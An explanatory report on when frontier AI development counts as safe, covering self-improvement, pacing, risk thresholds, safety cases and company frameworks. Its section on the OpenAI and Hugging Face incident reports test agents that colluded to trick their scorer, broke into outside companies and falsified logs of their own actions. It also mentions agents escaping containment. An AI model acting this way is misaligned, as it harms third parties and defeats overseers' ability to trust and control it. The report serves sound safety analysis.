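# When AI development counts as safe, and why developers continue while urging caution

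## Companies that build AI and warn about it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them.

The people who run these companies say openly that their technology could do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance through a cyberattack or bioterrorism. He also warned of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct, and he expects serious economic disruption. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warned that power could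 become concentrated, because a few people with a large computer may soon manage projects that once took thousands of experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), raised the same worry about concentrated power in *Our principles*.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these fears, and it has to do with how developers make the models. Pachocki describes AI as grown more than designed. Training repeats one simple adjustment a vast number of times and produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Alignment means making such a system reliably act as its developers and users intend. This is hard because a capable model keeps encountering situations unlike those in its training, and developers cannot be sure that the behaviour they rewarded will carry over.

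The people who warn about AI also expect it to do a great deal of good. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes about his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. It ranges from AI that writes routine code to AI that designs and trains its own successor without human help. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark described how coding had changed at Anthropic. Up to 2023, staff wrote code much as people at other technology companies did. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps without constant supervision, to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026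 the agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. Anthropic did not have a model that could build its successor without human help, and Favaro and Clark did not treat that as inevitable.

Favaro and Clark's figures show uneven progress. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark caution that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Claude had also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, the task was to speed up the training code for a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The best model in April 2026 averaged about a 52-fold speedup, compared with threefold for a model from a year earlier.

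Models could already carry out much of the research, but people were still better at choosing its direction. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and had a separate model judge whether the human or the AI had proposed the better next step. The AI's proposal was judged better 64% of the time with the best model of April 2026, up from 51% with the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's proposal was judged better only about 20% of the time.

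Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But *RSI Is the New AGI*, a survey of reactions to Anthropic's piece, reports that many observers saw a large gap between true self-improvement and coding agents directed by human engineers.

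Speed became a safety question in 2026, although that dispute was unresolved. People still do much of the work of checking AI, such as reviewing code, studying how models behave and deciding which test results to trust. If AI speeds up development but not checking, the checking falls behind. Anthropic had already experienced a mild form of this problem when its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Errors could also compound. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which today's rare alignment failures become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

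### Pausing and pacing

A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrate the difference between pausing and pacing AI development. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and wants to use it to help build a better one. Under a pause, work on the better model stops. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that a government could enforce this by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Under pacing, work on the better model continues more slowly. In one version, a company must wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research, so the January model could not contribute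 until October. The better model would arrive later, and people would have nine months to study the January model before it could influence the new model's design.

Definitions of pacing differ. Lifland and colleagues count a temporary pause as the first and crudest way of pacing, while Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A developer can therefore commit to pacing without agreeing that anyone should ever stop.

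### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another inside a closed test environment. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks.

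Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what happened next. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Much of this traffic was about finding a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, rather than solving the tasks as set. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though these were likely to ruin their own results.

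That search led them to Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. About 700 agents took part in an attack on its systems. Over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in quickly, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early reports, such as Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), described a theft of the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

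OpenAI had a right to redact non-public information from these findings, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They took no payment, and their remit did not include OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

The direct damage was small. The agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and, according to Nolan, reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests.

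Developers still took it as a warning, partly because of what it showed about alignment. Pachocki pointed out that the agents respected one boundary, by not trying to manipulate people into giving them access, but crossed others that OpenAI's training should equally have taught them to respect. The training had worked only in part, and nobody had known in advance which part would work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also doubted tighter security would be enough as agents grow more capable.

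Amodei worried that the next such swarm, if it were as poorly aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The investigation does not test that forecast, but it does establish that large numbers of agents can organise themselves around a goal that nobody gave them. Altman described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

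### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Before these events, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed it. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the letter, the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Amodei thought then, and still thinks, that a pause at that time made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

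A broader appeal followed in October 2025, when about 50,000 people, by the Center for AI Safety's count, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it.

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote in an Anthropic piece on self-improvement that the world should have the option to slow down or pause AI development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported the piece as a call for an industry-wide pause, which is a stronger position than the one they took.

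OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Reported counts of the signatories range from 1,134 to more than 1,200, and Amodei and Pachocki were among them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

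The warnings grew stronger in September. On the 6th Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic because it seemed more careful, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On the 12th Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that Musk replied "Dario is right" and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI also halted the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after another agent escaped from a closed environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company called the halt "a real competitive cost".

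On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people.

Neither company proposed to stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in his essay, and also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described their belief that people must stay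 in control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it.

Some AI developers say that their work is dangerous and that they should continue it. Both claims can be true if their taking part reduces the danger. If it does not, they are helping to cause the harm they warn about.

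## What it means for AI to be safe and not only beneficial

A technology is beneficial if it does more good than harm. It is safe if its worst outcomes are rare and limited enough to be acceptable. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases is a reason to think AI is beneficial, but it is not evidence about how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

Suppose a project has a 99% chance of saving 200 million lives and a 1% chance of killing a billion people. Its expected value, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 188 million lives saved (0.99 × 200 million − 0.01 × 1 billion). Someone who cares only about that average should go ahead, but no regulator would license a power station with a 1% chance of killing a billion people, however cheap its electricity.

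Some economists would accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits. In slang, p(doom) is the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something as bad. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high that probability could go before a benevolent planner would turn down the faster growth that AI might bring. Such a planner could decide that the gains justify the danger even if the danger is high.

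Safety rules take benefits into account, but only when limits are being set. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators should always weigh benefits at that stage. US nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal when they set theirs. Once a limit is in force, a company usually cannot justify exceeding it by citing the good it does.

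### How nuclear power and aviation set limits

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or company will accept. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each year that a nuclear plant runs, British regulators consider the risk of death to an individual member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

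Some regulators are much stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times lower. An accident that kills 1,000 people may therefore have a yearly probability of at most 1 in a billion.

Limits vary widely between industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Even the most lenient of these is 10,000 times stricter than the 1% in the example above, and it applies to an accident a million times smaller.

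Engineers can work with such tiny numbers because they have decades of accident records and can test a valve or an engine by itself. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear and aviation safety starts from a fixed set of scenarios that the plant or aircraft must withstand, then uses probability estimates to cover a wider range of possible failures, including complex interactions between parts. This approach is hard to copy for AI because an AI system is not made of components that engineers can evaluate separately.

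### What researchers have proposed for AI

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers stricter safeguards. Developers can test for an ability far more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But an ability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

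Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk, such as that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would then trace how a model could contribute to that damage and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds that the developer tests for. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to choose the limits, because a company gains from a risky release while other people bear much of the harm.

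In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), a group of experts at Oxford, suggest sorting AI systems into risk tiers, with the safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. As an example, they describe a scheme in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Both figures are far above aviation's one in a billion. Under their proposal, a developer should not release a system if safeguards cannot bring it down to an acceptable tier. For harms that nobody can quantify, they would describe scenarios in words and set the tiers by how much of a scenario had come true. They also point out that choosing the levels is a political decision, which governments have so far left to the companies.

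The companies have made little use of that freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and had no criterion for accepting the risk of misalignment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found two wider gaps. Developers often leave no safety margin for risks that tests miss or safeguards that fail, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. They also tend to judge each risk separately, without considering whether all the risks together are acceptable.

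### Why the probability is so hard to estimate

The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, partly because AI has never caused one on the scale people fear, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different people to estimate each one, which makes it harder to steer the final number.

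Lacking data, researchers ask experts, who disagree widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question, the median was between 40% and 60%, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses by well-known researchers that range from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

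*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts judged the risk of lesser catastrophes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If AI development carried on as usual, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Five areas stayed above 10% even if people took pragmatic precautions. These included weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. A single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so these figures do not mean that the experts expect mass death.

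These numbers are guesses and may all be badly wrong, but they are still a problem for anyone who calls frontier AI safe. A nuclear operator has to give regulators good reason to believe that the risk is below the limit. Nobody has yet done that for AI, where informed people's guesses run from zero to near certainty.

### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk from a single model is not enough, because developers keep making new models. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that 20 models cause no catastrophe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Five developers would reach 20 models after releasing four each.

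| Chance of catastrophe per model | After 5 models | After 20 models | After 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

To keep the total below 1% over 20 models, each model would have to stay below about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

The calculation assumes that each model's risk is independent, but developers use similar methods, so their models may share the same flaws. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a row of coins that all land the same way as the first. If the risk came entirely from one shared uncertainty about whether the technology is safe, 20 models would be no more dangerous than one, and the total would stay at 1%. The actual total is probably between 1% and the figure for independent risks. The calculation also assumes that the risk per model stays the same, but more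 capable models could be more dangerous, and better safeguards could reduce the danger.

Other industries deal with accumulating risks by limiting the total. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and the blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, so a launch company has to add up its risks. For AI, the total would have to cover every developer because, as Caputo and colleagues note, society bears the combined risk from all of them.

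### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a harm. Marginal risk is how much one action changes that chance, compared with not taking the action. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8%, but would be 10% if a certain careful company did not exist. The company's marginal risk is then minus two percentage points, and the world is better off with it. But an 8% chance of catastrophe is still unsafe by any standard that nuclear or aviation regulators use, and the company's own models may account for part of that 8%.

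Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. If that is true, it is a good reason for Anthropic to exist, but it does not make what the company builds safe.

Marginal risk is useful because people can often measure it. Testers can compare how close a novice gets to obtaining a dangerous biological agent with an AI model and with an ordinary internet search. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as AI systems that escape human control.

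Whether a new model looks safe depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare it with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that the second comparison can make every model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each model adds half a percentage point of risk and then becomes the baseline for the next, ten models add five points, but each comparison shows an increase of only half a point.

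The baseline can also be a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies referred explicitly or implicitly to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI remained more protective than the rival.

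If one dangerous AI model is already freely available, restricting a second protects few people. Even so, an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know enough about each other's models and safeguards to judge how much protection a restriction would give. A second model can also add to the harm, because some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and because people can combine two models to do things that neither could do alone.

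A reader of *marginal risk is bs* replied with a calculation showing that the risk one developer adds can be small even when the total risk is very high. The calculation assumes several developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough to prevent that. With two developers, the chance that AI kills everyone is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, but since all three are identical, each can use the same small increase to excuse its own work.

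Developers can report both overall and marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised safety policy, describes a commitment to assess both in reports published every three to six months.

### Tests, safety cases and proofs

Whatever limit society chooses, somebody has to show that an AI system stays within it. The weakest standard requires only that testers look for harm and find none. In practice, this standard puts the burden of proof on the people who suspect a problem, because the developer can go ahead unless they find one.

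*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they need about three million trials without a failure.

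AI developers can run millions of trials, but making those trials resemble real use is harder. People will attack the system in ways the testers did not think of, and the world will change after the tests end. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to explain why disaster is unlikely, and a reviewer can reject a weak explanation without having to find a failure first. Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to illustrate the value of such understanding. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of how bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

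AI still lacks a theory of that kind, which limits what a safety case can establish. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technology whose dangers they knew fairly well. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has imagined, and a polished one could give readers a false sense of safety.

#### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would go further and require a mathematical guarantee. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A safety specification defines precisely which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification, or that its chance of violating the specification stays below a known bound. Both kinds of proof assume that the world model is right.

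One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would require the system to refuse sequences that could help produce a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. For each sequence it approved, the system would have to prove that the risk of harmful use was below a cautious limit. Finding the proof might be very difficult, but checking it is much easier, and people can inspect the short program that does the checking.

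Under this approach, the developer alone must supply a valid proof before the system can run. Regulators and the public can concentrate on whether the specification and the assumptions are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide together how much risk the specification should allow.

The world model is the weak point, because a proof about DNA is only as reliable as the biology it assumes, and nobody has a mathematical description of everything a general-purpose AI might affect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the proof-based method, as a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold, but concludes that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

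*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises another objection, from the theory of computation. It proves that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be error-free, cover every case and finish in a practical amount of time all at once. A checker that sometimes returns no verdict is still possible. A regulator could refuse any system that the checker could not certify, but would then turn away some safe systems too. Developers would have to design their systems so that their safety could be proved, which may mean giving up some capability.

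The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind a programme that Dalrymple originally led. The first plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI then advanced faster than expected, and the agency cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

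Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants AI agents to produce software together with proofs that it is correct. This could help with safety. For instance, proofs about the software that confines AI agents might close some of the gaps through which agents can escape from a test environment. But proving that this software is correct doesn't show how a frontier model will behave once a developer deploys it to do useful work.

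### Consent

Even a technology that meets a strict risk limit imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. A patient can refuse an operation and a traveller can take the train instead of flying, but nobody can opt out of a global AI catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one of the grounds for accepting a risk, separate from its size.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would be lifted only with both "broad scientific consensus" about safety and control and "strong public buy-in". It therefore requires something close to consent as well as safety. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists supporters as different as Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's web page lists 71,390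 signatures.

The scientific condition guards against the public supporting superintelligence without understanding the danger. Public support is a separate condition because, even if scientists agreed that developers could control superintelligence, most people might still not want to live in a world where machines had made them economically obsolete. That obsolescence would not count as a harm under a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

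Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people agreed with the statement in the organisers' own polling, while 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners are not ideal pollsters for their own cause, but the gap is wide. The harder objection is that the statement does not say how many scientists, or whose public, must agree before the ban is lifted. A few determined sceptics could perhaps keep it in place indefinitely. Public support is also weaker than consent, because a majority in a few rich countries could still impose the risk on everyone else.

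### Amodei's "very small" risk

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. People can never reduce the risks to zero, Amodei writes in the November 2026 essay, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

The point about choices is fair, since a probability of 5% in a survey is a guess about what people will do, and they can do better. But Amodei puts no number on "very small", which could mean 1% to one reader and one in a million to another. He also doesn't say whether the phrase covers one model, one company or the whole industry, or how many years it covers. Without those details, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company has met its own standard.

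Others doubt that AI development can meet this standard on its current path. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably international coordination. Lifland also expects that people will inevitably disagree about which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is very immature.

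In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing advanced AI safely depends on three abilities: making new capabilities safe, tracking and forecasting the risk, and holding development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Amodei's claim depends on all three abilities. Better training and safeguards might well make the risk very small, but Anthropic would still need a trustworthy estimate of the risk to know whether they had, and the ability to stop if they had not.

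## What a developer would have to do and show

No law or standard yet lists everything a developer must do before releasing a frontier model. Companies, evaluators and legislators have each proposed parts of such a list, and these parts are mostly compatible. Many apply long before the model's public release.

### From the decision to train to release

Under the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026, which Lifland quotes, a developer about to train a model much more capable than its last would have to complete a risk assessment before training starts and another before its own staff begin to use the model. Both would cover alignment, monitoring and security. The first assessment can only be a forecast, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. But it makes the company consider whether its safeguards will be ready when training ends, while a delay would still cause fairly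 little disruption.

Once training is under way, a developer has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND, a research institute, grades the security of weights from SL1 to SL5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. Security at that level should stop most routine operations by the world's leading intelligence agencies. Nobody is sure that a company can manage this. The talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* mentions a debate about how long anyone could keep out a determined state.

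Next, testers find out what the model can do. They have to try hard and give it good instructions and tools, or it will look weaker than it is. Such tests are losing some of their value. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

The developer should then assess the model's alignment before its own staff start to use it. A badly aligned model could do great harm at this stage, even if the public never sees it. According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems used inside a developer may have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. In an alignment assessment, testers put the model in many situations, try to provoke bad behaviour, and use interpretability methods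 to examine its internal workings. Anthropic also plans to test its own auditing methods by attacking them.

Since no assessment catches everything, the developer also has to monitor the model at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that review records of its models' actions. Other measures apply while the model is working, such as confining an agent to a closed environment or having someone review its code before the company adopts it. Anthropic's stated goal is an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development activities and AI systems search those logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees as well as by models.

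Before release, the developer adds safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Approved researchers may get exemptions, and outsiders can earn money by finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. After release, the developer has to report serious incidents so that other companies and the authorities learn about them before they happen again.

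At every stage, someone needs the authority to stop and the willingness to use it even when stopping is expensive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the elements that companies' policies share, a commitment to stop developing a model if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Each company judges for itself whether that has happened. Amodei would also give the government power to block commercial releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk.

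### How company frameworks join the requirements

Most developers organise these steps as if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before the developer trains it further, uses it internally or sells it. These rules let people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree on what to do when it does. For example, a company that thinks AI is nowhere near being able to make weapons gives up nothing by promising to take precautions once it can.

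Twelve companies had published such frameworks by late 2025, most after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different words for similar ideas. The comparison below uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

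| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
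| Levels | One threshold for each danger | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical capability levels", one or more for each danger |
| What crossing a threshold triggers | A strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, with a list of safeguards that the argument will probably need | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security matched to the level, and a safety case before general release |
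| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight by the board and a trust | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | The company's internal governance bodies |

All three companies leave the decision to their own people. They differ more in what they count as dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, even if a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission also fits poorly with Amodei's own proposal in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to require outside testing for four dangers, including cybersecurity.

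Anthropic used to attach a fixed package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, to each threshold. It now asks for a "strong argument" instead, because it believes it cannot specify in advance which tests or safeguards a future model will need. The company admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

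#### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate even more.

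Doubling the pace here means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. If developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and made their methods three times as efficient, they would make a ninefold gain in one year (3 × 3) and an 81-fold gain in two (9 × 9). To double its pace, a developer would therefore have to achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year, and an 18-fold gain would fall far short. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough either, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

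In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. Although the company's early-warning threshold was precise, the two disagreed about whether those models had crossed it, and METR thought it plausible that they already had.

### A biological-weapons threshold, from test to decision

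A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

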